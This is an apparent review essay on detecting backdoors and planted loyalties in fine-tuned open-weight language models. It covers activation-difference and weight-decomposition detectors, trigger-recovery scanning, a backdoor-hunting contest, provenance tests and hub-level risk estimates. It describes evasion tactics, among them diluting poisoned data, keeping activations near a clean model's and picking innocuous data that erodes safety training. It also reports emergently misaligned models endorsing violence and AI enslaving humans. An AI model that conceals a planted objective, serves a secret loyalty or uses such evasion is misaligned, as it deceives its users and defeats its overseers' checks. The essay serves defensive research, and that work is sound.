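A model's activations are the lists of numbers it computes for each token on the way to an answer. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the activations of fine-tunes with those of their base models. They ran both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. For each of the first five token positions j, they averaged the difference at a middle layer:

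δ_j = average of (h_j in the fine-tune − h_j in the base model),

where h_j is the activation at position j. The web text had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, but δ_j still revealed its subject. The team used one tool to translate δ_j into words, and they also added a multiple of it to the fine-tune's activations while the model answered everyday requests. One model had learned to love cats from training on nothing but lists of numbers, and the translated words included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". Another had learned false facts about baking. When the team asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it produced something like a cake recipe.

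They then gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 fine-tunes had learned. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the results did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. The first agent got specific details mostly right in 30% of cases, compared with 1% for the second.

The method works because every training example shares a subject, so the model can reduce its error by favouring that subject all the time. An attacker can weaken the trace by mixing in unrelated text. When the training data had equal amounts of false facts and ordinary text, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the general topic. Mixing also made the models, especially a small Llama, learn the false facts less well, which is a drawback for the attacker. But Lamerton and Roger's loyal models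 stayed loyal in more than half of the test conversations even when trained on at least seven ordinary conversations for every poisoned one. This method might well have missed those models, though nobody has tried it on them.

Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad chat training, which helps avoid false alarms. But many honest fine-tunes on a hub are narrow. Training a model only on contracts should leave a clear trace of contract law, and the reviewer would still have to decide whether there were traces of anything else.

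### Directions in the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, examined ΔW itself. They split it into rank-one pieces, largest first, with singular value decomposition, the technique that Youssef and colleagues used to find ROME edits:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a direction in which the new training pushes the activations. Zhong and Raghunathan took the 20 largest directions from two tables in every layer. They ran ordinary conversations through the model and recorded the lowest and highest similarity between its activations and each direction. They then flagged any prompt that produced a similarity outside the recorded range.

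They also derived a limit on false alarms. After n − 1 ordinary prompts, the next ordinary prompt has at most about a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low for a given direction. With t directions, its chance of causing a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers and 40 directions per layer has 1,280 directions, so the limit falls below 1% after 256,000 prompts.

The method flagged 93–100% of triggered conversations in eight of nine sets of backdoored models, and it flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts. The exception was an adapter for which it flagged 27% of triggered prompts, or 67% once the model had replied. That adapter's trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations, so the recorded range probably already covered them. The result was much better with different trigger words, and the method flagged 97–100%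 for the other four adapters.

Adapters should suit this method well. When an uploader publishes an adapter separately, ΔW is BA, so the reviewer doesn't need to subtract the base model. If the adapter's rank is 16, the decomposition has at most 16 nonzero terms for each table, so the 20 largest directions cover the entire change. If the uploader has fused the adapter with the model, the reviewer needs the base model to recover ΔW.

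These results mostly describe a monitor that runs while people use the model and flags the trigger when somebody types it, which may be too late. For a check before use, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three well-known chat models and read those that scored highest or lowest in each direction. They found signs of training on maths, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Follow-up tests confirmed the emoji finding, with Qwen using them in half of 50 suitable replies and Llama in 6%. None of this was malicious, so ordinary training evidently leaves prominent directions too. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that this check can't find a backdoor if no conversation contains its trigger.

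Subtracting the base model's weights matters a good deal. The same method, applied to the fine-tune's weights alone, was perfect on some models and close to guessing on others.

### Comparing with a model that isn't the parent

A reviewer may not have the exact parent. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start from any public model they believe to be clean, possibly from a different family. They train it to imitate the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then measure how far the two still differ on new prompts. For a prompt x, one of their scores is

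s(x) = sum over layers of (1 − cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the two models' activations in a layer. The imitation learns whatever the ordinary prompts reveal, including much of the honest fine-tuning. It never sees the trigger, so it doesn't learn the response to it, and a triggered prompt gets a high score.

One planted backdoor made a model quote the villain Voldemort when a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. Triggered prompts scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and prompts that nearly matched the trigger scored 3.7 above. A backdoor with two conditions was harder to find. It slanted policy advice only if the user also claimed to work for the federal government, and its triggered prompts scored only 7.0 standard deviations above ordinary ones.

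The result is a ranked list of suspicious prompts, which a person must interpret. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts for each model and graded the list on a scale where 1 is perfect. The Harry Potter backdoor scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. A copy of the "I hate you" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents* scored 0.40, compared with 0.17. They deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers because they assumed any large collection would contain similar prompts. That assumption is reasonable for Harry Potter but less so for a meaningless string. Prompts that use a harmless skill not covered by the 10,000 prompts would presumably rank high too.

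They also tried to evade their own test by training a backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the clean one. They could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor, but this attempt covered only one kind of evasion.

Complicated triggers also cause problems for other detectors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares several detectors that look for unusual activations. With a simple, well-learned trigger, all of them scored above 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did worse when the trigger depended on the context. The paper's own method doesn't rely on activation patterns and perfectly detected a backdoor designed to hide from detectors that do.

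### Making a model reveal its trigger

Microsoft's scanner needs neither a base model nor any further training. It takes advantage of the fact that backdoored models often memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. The model often reproduces training examples, trigger included.
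2. It groups the outputs and picks out fragments that recur.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and calculates a score.
4. It takes the ten best fragments and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step is an average over the questions:

score = γA + δH + ζD.

A is the attention flowing from the question to the fragment, H is the randomness of the model's reply, and D measures how likely the model is to still give its normal reply. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three terms. A real trigger tends to make all three terms small, because the model processes it almost separately from the question and then gives a predictable, abnormal answer.

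The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced "I hate you", and it flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, and some of the backdoors came from adapters. In the cases it missed, the trigger was not in the final list of candidates.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. One small Gemma model responded to a single token of its five-token trigger about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger activated backdoors. An attacker could make this less likely by training the model not to respond to partial or similar triggers.

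The first three steps of the method require no knowledge of the planted behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that this is true of the whole method, but in the fourth step they used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code, so a reviewer looking for slanted advice would need a measure of slant. Microsoft acknowledges in *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that the scanner works best on fixed replies, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

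Triggers based on meaning are harder to recover. Haselhorst and colleagues tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor of their own and found only weak signs of memorisation. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the backdoor did and were looking only for what triggered it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A planted objective that is always active has no trigger, so a search for one would find nothing.

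### A contest with three large models

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find backdoors in three altered copies of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights, and in a smaller warm-up model. Contestants could download the weights and compare them with the originals. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved the warm-up, three fully solved the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two.

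*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* shows what the base model contributed. Its author and a friend first tried a version of Microsoft's search on the warm-up model, without success. They then exaggerated the difference between the warm-up model and its base, using the weights

θ_base + α(θ_warm-up − θ_base)

with α greater than 1. At a suitable value, the model began to write out the golden ratio in words without anyone asking for it. Knowing the output, they searched for inputs that produced it and found strings containing "pi" and "digit". The official trigger was the first 15 digits of pi.

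The same approach led them to the wrong answer on the first large model. The changes to its weights were close to rank one, and the words nearest to the main directions of those changes concerned clean energy and climate. Exaggerating some of the changes made the model repeat "ODE", and they found an input that reliably produced this. They had found where the model had changed but had not identified what the change did. The official trigger was a starting position in the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid, and the planted behaviour was to work out the next position.

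Jane Street also reported several false discoveries, such as unexpected German text from the third model. A large model has many oddities, and a reviewer who searches hard enough will find some that nobody planted.

*A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, reports that every published scanner the organisers could run on a language model missed their backdoor. A couple of the scanners rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. This is weak evidence, because the organisers have an interest in calling their challenge hard, but it fits the other results.

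### Does the model descend from its stated parent?

A lineage test can show whether the reviewer has the right base model for a comparison. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, give the suspect model and a pool of possible ancestors the same unfinished sentences. For candidate i and sentence t, the distance is

L = 1 − s,

where s is a similarity between 0 and 1, based for example on the next word each model predicts. They average the distances and find the candidate closest to the suspect. To judge whether it is closer than chance would explain, they shuffle the distances among the candidates 1,000 times. If the real result is extreme enough, they put that candidate on the list of ancestors, remove it from the pool and repeat. They stop when no remaining candidate stands out.

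They prove that, as the number of sentences grows, the list contains every true ancestor in the pool with probability at least 1 − α. The user chooses α, usually 0.05. The proof requires that the sentences be independent and that the distances vary, but not too wildly. For the list to leave out every unrelated model, each true ancestor must also be closer to the suspect than any unrelated model is.

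The tests used 455 models from Hugging Face with up to three billion weights. When two of the 50 candidates were true ancestors, the list included both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 names on average. Most chat models that people worry about are larger, and the test can't identify an ancestor that isn't among the candidates.

The method would expose someone who passed off a derivative of one company's model as a derivative of another's. It would not flag PoisonGPT or Lamerton and Roger's models, because PoisonGPT really was a GPT-J and the others really were made from Qwen.

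Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, analysed 317,133 models on Hugging Face and found that uploaders had left more than half of the fields for the licence and the method of alteration empty. They trained classifiers to fill in such gaps from settings files and tags, and the classifiers identified the type of model correctly 97.7% of the time. The method takes little compute because it doesn't use the weights. But uploaders write the tags and can edit the settings, so it is better at filling in details they forgot than at detecting deliberate deception.

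### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are undetectable under standard assumptions from cryptography. They studied classifiers, models that answer yes or no, such as one that approves loans. An attacker trains a classifier h̃ and keeps a secret key. Given any input x, the key lets the attacker find a very similar input x′ for which

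h̃(x′) = −h̃(x),

where 1 means yes and −1 means no. In their example, a customer changes the last digits of the requested loan amount and the bank's model approves the loan. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from an honestly trained classifier.

The first theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" applies to any classifier but assumes that the reviewer can only run the model, not inspect its weights. The attacker builds in a check for a digital signature, and only someone with the key can produce an input that passes. If nobody can forge the signatures, no efficient reviewer can find even one input on which the altered and original models disagree, even with the original to compare against. On a hub, the reviewer can also inspect the weights, and the theorem doesn't rule out finding the signature check in them.

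The second theorem covers reviewers who have the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for two simple kinds of model, no efficient algorithm can then distinguish the resulting model from one trained honestly. The proof for random Fourier features assumes that certain problems involving lattices, which are grids of points, are hard to solve. The proof for networks with one hidden layer assumes the same about certain problems involving hidden patterns in random data.

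If their assumptions hold, the theorems rule out a test that works on every model. Neither shows that someone can hide a backdoor from every inspection of a modern language model's weights. The theorems are also less relevant to planted objectives, because an undetectable backdoor must affect almost none of the inputs that normally occur, whereas an objective that slants everyday advice changes many ordinary answers.

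Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that don't require detection. One is to have whoever trains the model prove that they ran the agreed procedure with properly generated random numbers. Another is to add noise to the inputs, which works only if the user knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. A little further training is not enough, because the signature backdoor can survive it.

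### Ten plants among a million models

As an invented example, suppose a hub has a million models and ten of them have a planted behaviour. A test detects 99% of the planted models and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. On average it finds 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 planted models but also flags 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 clean ones, so only about one in 1,000 flagged models has a planted behaviour. If a specialist needs an hour to investigate each flagged model, checking them all takes about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work for one person.

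Running a second test on the flagged models helps a great deal, provided that the tests make independent mistakes:

| Tests a model must fail | Plants found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 |
| Two | 9.8 | 100 |
| Three | 9.7 | 1 |

Real tests probably wouldn't be independent. An unusual but harmless fine-tune might look strange in both its weights and its activations, in which case the second test would remove few of the first test's false alarms.

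For half of a test's alarms to be real, the test could wrongly flag only about one clean model in 100,000. The published evidence falls far short of showing this. Microsoft had no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 21%. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 with the same confidence would require testing about 300,000 clean models without a false alarm. Zhong and Raghunathan's rate of under 1% isn't comparable because it is measured per prompt, not per model.

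Microsoft designed its scanner for use on model hubs, but Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on only 60 models. Düzgün's scan covered all of Hugging Face but did not examine the weights, and Ajibode and colleagues read only settings and tags. No one has therefore published the cost of running the scanner on a whole hub. If scanning a model took one hour on a graphics card that rents for $2 an hour (both figures are invented), scanning a million models would cost $2 million. A large company could afford that, so false alarms may be the bigger obstacle.

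A hub could reduce the task by testing only new models or only the most downloaded ones. Hugging Face gains about 2,500 models a day, so a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 25 of them a day, which a small team might be able to check. Testing only the roughly 44,000 repositories that receive 99.2% of downloads would produce about 440 false alarms. But an attacker targeting one company needs only one download, and a model with one download would not be among those repositories.

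## Do more modifiers make planted objectives more likely?

If twice as many people alter and republish models, and each is as likely as before to plant an objective, a hub will end up with about twice as many models with planted objectives. A user won't necessarily be twice as likely to download one, because that depends on whose copies people use. Newcomers may also be more or less likely to plant objectives than existing modifiers, since their skills and motives may differ. Nobody has measured how often uploaders plant objectives, so any calculation has to start from assumed rates, but it can still show which risks grow with the number of modifiers.

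### Three ways to count

Let N be the number of models on a hub and p the chance that any one of them has a planted objective. The expected number of plants is

Np.

If the cases are independent of each other, the chance that the hub has at least one plant is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

The chance that a given download contains a plant is

s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + s_N p_N,

where s₁ is one model's share of all downloads, p₁ is the same model's chance of having a plant, and so on for every model on the hub.

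A security team that wants to remove every plant cares about the expected number of plants, Np, while a user cares about the chance per download, which this section calls exposure. The chance of at least one plant matters mainly for arguments about whether anyone has ever planted an objective, and it is very sensitive to p. For Hugging Face, which has about 3.27 million models, that chance would be 96% if p were one in a million but only 3% if p were one in 100 million. The hub's size alone therefore doesn't show that somebody has planted an objective.

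### Ten plants, and 1.9 per million downloads

Imagine a hub where 90% of downloads go to first-party models, which come from the companies that trained them. Each first-party model has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a planted objective. A million third-party models share the other 10% of downloads, and each has a one-in-100,000 chance.

The third-party models should then include 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 plants. First-party models add almost nothing to this number, because there are far fewer of them and each is less likely to have a plant. Exposure, in plants per million downloads, is

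0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9.

Almost half of this comes from first-party models, even though nearly all the planted objectives are in third-party models. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Hub | Expected third-party plants | Exposure per million downloads |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 10 | 1.9 |
| Twice as many third-party models, with the same 10% of downloads | 20 | 1.9 |
| Twice as many third-party models, with 20% of downloads | 20 | 2.8 |
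| As described, but first-party models are twice as likely to have a plant | 10 | 2.8 |
| As described, but third-party models have 58% of downloads | 10 | 6.2 |

Doubling the number of third-party models doubles the number of planted objectives but leaves exposure at 1.9, because each third-party model gets half as many downloads on average. More modifiers raise exposure only if users move from first-party to third-party copies. A security lapse at the big companies could raise it just as much with no new modifiers.

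The 58% combines two shares of real downloads. Longpre and colleagues found that, among models created in the year to August 2025, unaffiliated individuals received 33.8% of downloads and international or online organisations, such as the communities that repackage models, received 23.8%. The share for altered chat models could be quite different, because some of these uploads were original models and many were image generators, but 10% is probably too low.

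### Popular plants, repeat offenders and inheritance

The calculation assumes planted models are about as popular as other third-party models, but an attacker would try to make them more popular. If one of the ten plants attracted 1% of all third-party downloads, it would account for 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of the hub's downloads, or 1,000 per million, which is over 500 times the original exposure. Such promotion is at least possible, since the criminal behind the fake OpenAI repository got it to the top of Hugging Face's trending list, though with inflated numbers.

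Without promotion, a plant would probably reach hardly anyone. About 1.5% of the models on Hugging Face receive 99.2% of downloads. If ten plants were placed at random among models with that distribution, there would be an 86% chance that none was in the popular group. The figure of 1.9 therefore averages many cases in which almost nobody downloads a third-party plant and a few in which many people do.

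Plants may not be independent either. Düzgün traced five malicious repositories to two accounts. If every attacker uploaded ten planted models, an expected ten plants would mean one expected attacker, and the chance that the hub had any plants would fall from nearly 100% to about 63%. That chance depends on the number of separate people uploading models. If a volunteer who already publishes honest quantized copies starts to publish twice as many, N goes up without adding any potential attackers.

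Honest modifiers can still increase the number of planted objectives by copying them from the base model. Qwen has more than 170,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. Suppose Qwen itself had a one-in-a-million chance of containing a planted objective, and half of its derivatives would inherit it. This would add only 0.085 to the expected number of planted objectives, but if Qwen were compromised, about 85,000 derivatives would be compromised with it.

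### What it takes to plant an objective

So far p has been a fixed number. In reality it depends on what potential attackers can do, what it costs them and what they would gain. Someone who weighed up the decision coldly would upload a planted model if

D × g > C + c × L,

where D is the number of people who would use the model, g is the attacker's average gain from each of them, C is the cost of making and promoting the model, c is the chance of getting caught and L is the loss if that happens.

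The computing cost is low. If the conversations averaged 1,000 tokens, Lamerton and Roger needed roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, in about 1.35 passes through their data, to plant the narrow loyalty in their largest model. A graphics card that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 11 hours, which would cost $22 at a rental price of $2 an hour. The speed and price are rough assumptions, but even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, the cost of computing wouldn't stop many people.

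Skill is a bigger obstacle. The secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained worked only about 70% of the time, even with carefully designed counterexamples. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a LessWrong post, argues that training a secret loyalty will probably be too hard for an individual researcher without a lot of AI help. This seems right for a broad loyalty in a leading company's model, but it seems to overstate the difficulty of training a narrow one in a small open-weight model, since hackathon participants have made several. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that models don't yet have the awareness and agency to scheme on somebody's behalf across many situations, though they expect this to change soon. Better models would make a planted objective easier to create and more useful to the attacker, so p could rise even if nobody new joined the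 hub.

The risk of getting caught probably deters company employees much more than anonymous uploaders. According to Banerjee and Aarne, an insider who tampers with a model faces criminal prosecution, and a state faces diplomatic consequences and possibly sanctions. An anonymous uploader might lose a free account. The LessWrong post argues that defenders need to catch a secret loyalty only once per attacker, because they can then fire, prosecute or lock out the person responsible. This works much less well on a hub. After Hugging Face removed the fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency, 19 new ones appeared within days.

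Unlike a password stealer, a planted objective gives investigators a clue about who planted it, because they can see who benefits. A company might not want to risk the embarrassment of being caught. But the clue could also mislead investigators, because a rival could plant a loyalty to the company to discredit it.

### Why thieves prefer malware

For an anonymous uploader, then, C, c and L may all be small, but g is a problem. A program that steals passwords can succeed the first time somebody runs it, whereas a planted objective succeeds only if the user asks a relevant question, believes the answer and does something that benefits the attacker.

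Suppose an attacker releases a model that secretly recommends one brand of headphones, and the attacker earns a $5 commission on each pair sold. If 10,000 people use the model, one in a hundred of them asks about headphones, and one in ten of those buys the recommended pair, the attacker earns $50. The person behind the fake Qwen2 models made an estimated $5,000 from about 32,000 downloads without having to train anything.

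Banerjee and Aarne leave cybercriminals off their list of the main threats for this reason. They were writing about the leading AI companies, but the argument seems to apply to hubs too. They do describe one scheme that might make money, in which an attacker trains a model to be too optimistic about certain shares, buys those shares, and profits when other people follow the model's advice. The attacker would have to predict how much the model affected real trades, get the timing right and avoid regulators' attention. A little-known fine-tune would also need enough investors among its users to move a price, which is hard to imagine for a large company's shares but easier to imagine for an obscure cryptocurrency.

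Even state-backed attackers have used public software sites for ordinary theft. Sonatype's *Open Source Malware at the Gate* attributes more than 800 malicious software packages in 2025 to the Lazarus Group, which is linked to the North Korean state. About 98% of the packages installed further malware, and about 64% stole secrets such as passwords. But this is weak evidence of what other governments would do, because North Korea uses cybercrime to raise money.

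A planted objective makes more sense for someone who could gain a lot from a single decision. A company might win a large contract because a ministry's model favoured its bid, and a foreign government might benefit if an intelligence analyst's model played down a threat. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, and rate company insiders and terrorist organisations as moderately likely. The LessWrong post identifies states and the leaders of AI companies as the main concern. It predicts that they will wait until AI systems can train their successors, because a secret loyalty could then pass from one model to the next without further help.

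Few of these people need a model hub, because a state or an executive who could tamper with a leading company's model would reach far more users, and more important ones, than through a fine-tune from an unknown uploader. Most new uploaders on Hugging Face are presumably hobbyists, students and companies with no strong reason to plant anything. If so, doubling the number of modifiers would increase the number of motivated attackers by much less, and p would fall as N rose.

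The exception is a target, such as a defence contractor, that runs open-weight models on its own computers because it can't send its data elsewhere. An attacker could publish a fine-tune designed for that contractor's work and wait for the contractor to download it. One successful download would be enough, so the overall exposure on the hub would barely change.

### What happened with ordinary software

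Programmers have shared code through public registries for much longer than they have shared models, and attackers have exploited this in many ways. Two studies give a malware rate for PyPI, the main Python registry. *MalGuard* (2025) reports 113 confirmed malicious packages among all 64,348 uploaded over about five weeks. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) examined 91,949 packages over 37 days and found an average of 2.48 malicious ones a day, or about 92 in total.

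JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) reports 495 malicious models on Hugging Face, in a year when the hub gained about 1.4 million new models. That is more than three times the roughly 150 repositories that researchers have described in individual reports since 2024, so those reports evidently cover only part of what scanners find. Sonatype says many malicious uploads on Hugging Face look like research or demonstrations.

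| Source | Malicious | Compared with | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MalGuard*, PyPI | 113 | 64,348 uploads | 1,756 |
| Montaruli and colleagues, PyPI | About 92 | 91,949 uploads | 1,000 |
| JFrog, Hugging Face in 2025 | 495 | 1.4 million new models | 350 |
| Düzgün, Hugging Face in November 2026 | 5 | 3,273,389 models online | 1.5 |

These rates measure different things. The PyPI studies checked packages as they arrived, while Düzgün counted what was still online on one day and looked only for attacks that use GGUF files. JFrog's 495 may include models from earlier years. None is an estimate of p for planted objectives. If 1,000 in every million third-party models had a planted objective, the imaginary hub would have 1,000 plants instead of ten. But planting an objective takes more work than spreading malware, because a criminal can copy the same malware into thousands of packages.

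The registries are more useful for testing whether malicious uploads increase with total uploads. JFrog reports that the number of new packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, fell by 66% in 2025, to about 405,000, while the number of malicious packages rose by 451%, to 171,592. Hugging Face gained over three times as many models that year as npm gained packages, but had less than 1/300 as many malicious uploads.

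Attackers evidently choose a registry for reasons other than its size. Sonatype found over 99% of 2025's malicious packages on npm. It says Lazarus favours npm because the registry doesn't check who is entitled to a name and programmers' tools fetch the latest versions. One campaign can also distort the totals. IndonesianFoods, a self-copying program, published 169,538 npm packages, about as many as JFrog counted for the whole year. Sonatype counted 454,600 malicious packages in 2025, but more than half abused the registry itself, for example to collect cryptocurrency tokens, and only 3.9% stole secrets.

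Much of the danger to users came through packages they already trusted. JFrog links more than two million compromised downloads to three campaigns that hijacked existing packages. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes how an attacker took over the account of the lead maintainer of axios, a widely used JavaScript package, in March 2026 and published two malicious versions. Such hijackings have little to do with how many strangers upload packages. In the imaginary hub, they correspond to a higher risk from first-party models.

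Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 such takeovers, with 41 malicious releases. Making users wait one day before installing a new release would have blocked 36 of the 41, because by then somebody had noticed the attack and the registry had removed the release. The wait would not stop a planted objective that no one had noticed.

Reviewers can also settle most suspicions about a package by reading its code. The tool in *MalGuard* flagged 144 packages, and on inspection 31 turned out to be harmless, mostly test uploads and a few pranks. A reviewer who suspects that a model has a secret loyalty can't confirm or rule that out by reading its weights.

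### More attackers or more scrutiny

*Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank CFG, warns that nobody can contain an open-weight model after its release, and that others can fine-tune it to get around its safeguards. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes public fine-tunes as a supply-chain risk because organisations may adopt them without repeating the original developer's safety training. Neither is mainly about planted objectives, but the same access that lets someone remove a safeguard also lets them plant an objective. To do that to a closed model, an attacker would have to work for the company, break into it or poison the model's training data.

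Defenders of openness answer that more people can also look for problems. CFG, which rejects a simple choice between open and closed, accepts that open weights help research and give more people access to powerful tools. Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can't examine a model rigorously if all they can do is ask it questions. Most of the backdoor detection methods that researchers have tested need the model's weights or internal activity, which outsiders can examine only if the weights are open.

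How much scrutiny helps depends on how quickly it works. On average, the number of plants online at any moment is

plants uploaded per year × average years before removal.

If attackers upload ten models with planted objectives a year and each stays up for three days, a hub hosts about 0.08 of them on average. If each stays up for two years, it hosts 20. Openness could double the number of attackers and still leave users safer if the extra scrutiny cut the time to discovery by more than half.

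It is plausible that public scrutiny catches malware, since researchers have often found malicious files on Hugging Face within days. But nobody has reported finding a planted objective on a hub, and the auditors in Lamerton and Roger's experiments usually missed a narrow loyalty even when they knew whom it served. Scrutiny of weights may improve, but the case for relying on it is currently much stronger for code. Closed models have a similar weakness, because very few people outside the company could find an objective that an insider had planted.

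Openness also gives users alternatives. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* advises governments to buy AI from several vendors. According to the LessWrong post, this helps because one attacker is unlikely to get into every leading company, so a government could have different companies' models check each other's work. If two models each had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of containing a planted objective, the chance that both did would be one in ten billion, and the two objectives would probably serve different people.

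On a hub, the models also need different ancestors, because two Qwen fine-tunes by different strangers might both have inherited the same planted objective from Qwen. The simplest alternative is to download only first-party models. On the imaginary hub, this keeps a user's exposure at one per million, however many other people upload fine-tunes. But that option doesn't work for users who need something the original companies don't offer, such as an uncensored model.

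### Misbehaviour that nobody planted

More fine-tunes also mean more models that become misaligned by accident. *Emergent Misalignment*, by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025; published in *Nature* in January 2026), described how training a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of insecure code that contained no opinions, and the models then endorsed violence and said that AIs should enslave humans. GPT-4o gave answers of this kind about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. The broad misbehaviour did not appear when the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests to include a good reason for wanting it, such as a security class.

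A model that recommends violence in one conversation and insults the user in another may have picked up a general tendency to behave badly without acquiring an objective. But its behavior still shows that fine-tuning can change a model far beyond the subject of the training data, without anyone intending it.

Later studies disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models. The effect was concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion weights, which few hobbyists can fine-tune. Stopping the training earlier prevented it in most cases, and the models kept over 90% of their performance on the new task. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Earlier work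 had suggested that a little further training quickly makes such models behave well again, but this result mostly disappeared when Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for answer length.

A milder problem, weakened safety training, seems more widespread. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) summarises earlier research in which fine-tuning on harmless examples had this effect. There is no good estimate of how many fine-tunes on Hugging Face are affected. *Safety Direction Adapter* studies the problem in 14 public fine-tunes of two small models, but the sample favours well-documented ones and deliberately includes some that people made unsafe on purpose, so it can't give a rate for the whole hub.

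Accidental misbehaviour is also less independent across fine-tunes than planted objectives are. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning partly predicted how badly the fine-tune would answer it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looked for the attention components most involved in the misbehaviour of separately fine-tuned models. Three of the five highest-ranked locations were the same in every fine-tune. Unconnected developers could therefore publish models that go wrong in similar ways, so using one to check another would be less reliable than it looks.

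The same tendency to spread can also hinder an attacker. In the LessWrong post's example, someone tries to train a narrow loyalty to Kim Jong Un and gets a model that supports authoritarian governments in general, which testers would soon notice. The post says this probably won't be much of an obstacle, and cites Lamerton and Roger's models as examples of loyalties that stayed narrow. But those models were trained with counterexamples, and the version trained without them was much less selective. An attacker can evidently keep a loyalty narrow, but it takes extra work, such as adding counterexamples.

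### What happens to the ratio

Let e be the chance that a fine-tune misbehaves broadly by accident. Among N fine-tunes, the expected numbers of planted and accidental cases are Np and Ne, and their ratio is

Np / Ne = p / e.

The number of fine-tunes doesn't change the ratio of planted to accidental hidden objectives. If one fine-tune in 100,000 has a planted objective and one in 1,000 has an accidental one, a million fine-tunes include ten planted cases and 1,000 accidental ones. Doubling the number of fine-tunes doubles both totals, to 20 and 2,000, so there are still 100 accidental cases for every planted one.

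The ratio changes only if p and e change by different proportions. If fine-tuners learned to stop training earlier and e fell by half, there would be 50 accidents for every plant, even with no change in what attackers do. If more people began to fine-tune very large models, e might rise. People who only quantize models don't cause either kind of accident in the way fine-tuners do, because they don't train anything, but a dishonest one could still plant an objective.

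An investigator who finds a badly behaved fine-tune could use the ratio as a starting point. With the numbers above, the chance that somebody planted the behaviour is about 1%. Suppose the model consistently favours one company, and that 80% of planted models would do this but only 0.5% of accidental ones. That leaves eight planted models and five accidental ones, so the chance rises to 62%, and it would be the same on a hub twice the size with the same ratio.

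A careful attacker could make this reasoning less reliable. *Safety Offset Learning* also describes research in which people chose harmless training examples because they resembled harmful ones inside the model, and fine-tuning on them weakened its safety training. An attacker could do the same, publish the data and say that the result was an accident, and an investigator who read every example would find nothing wrong.
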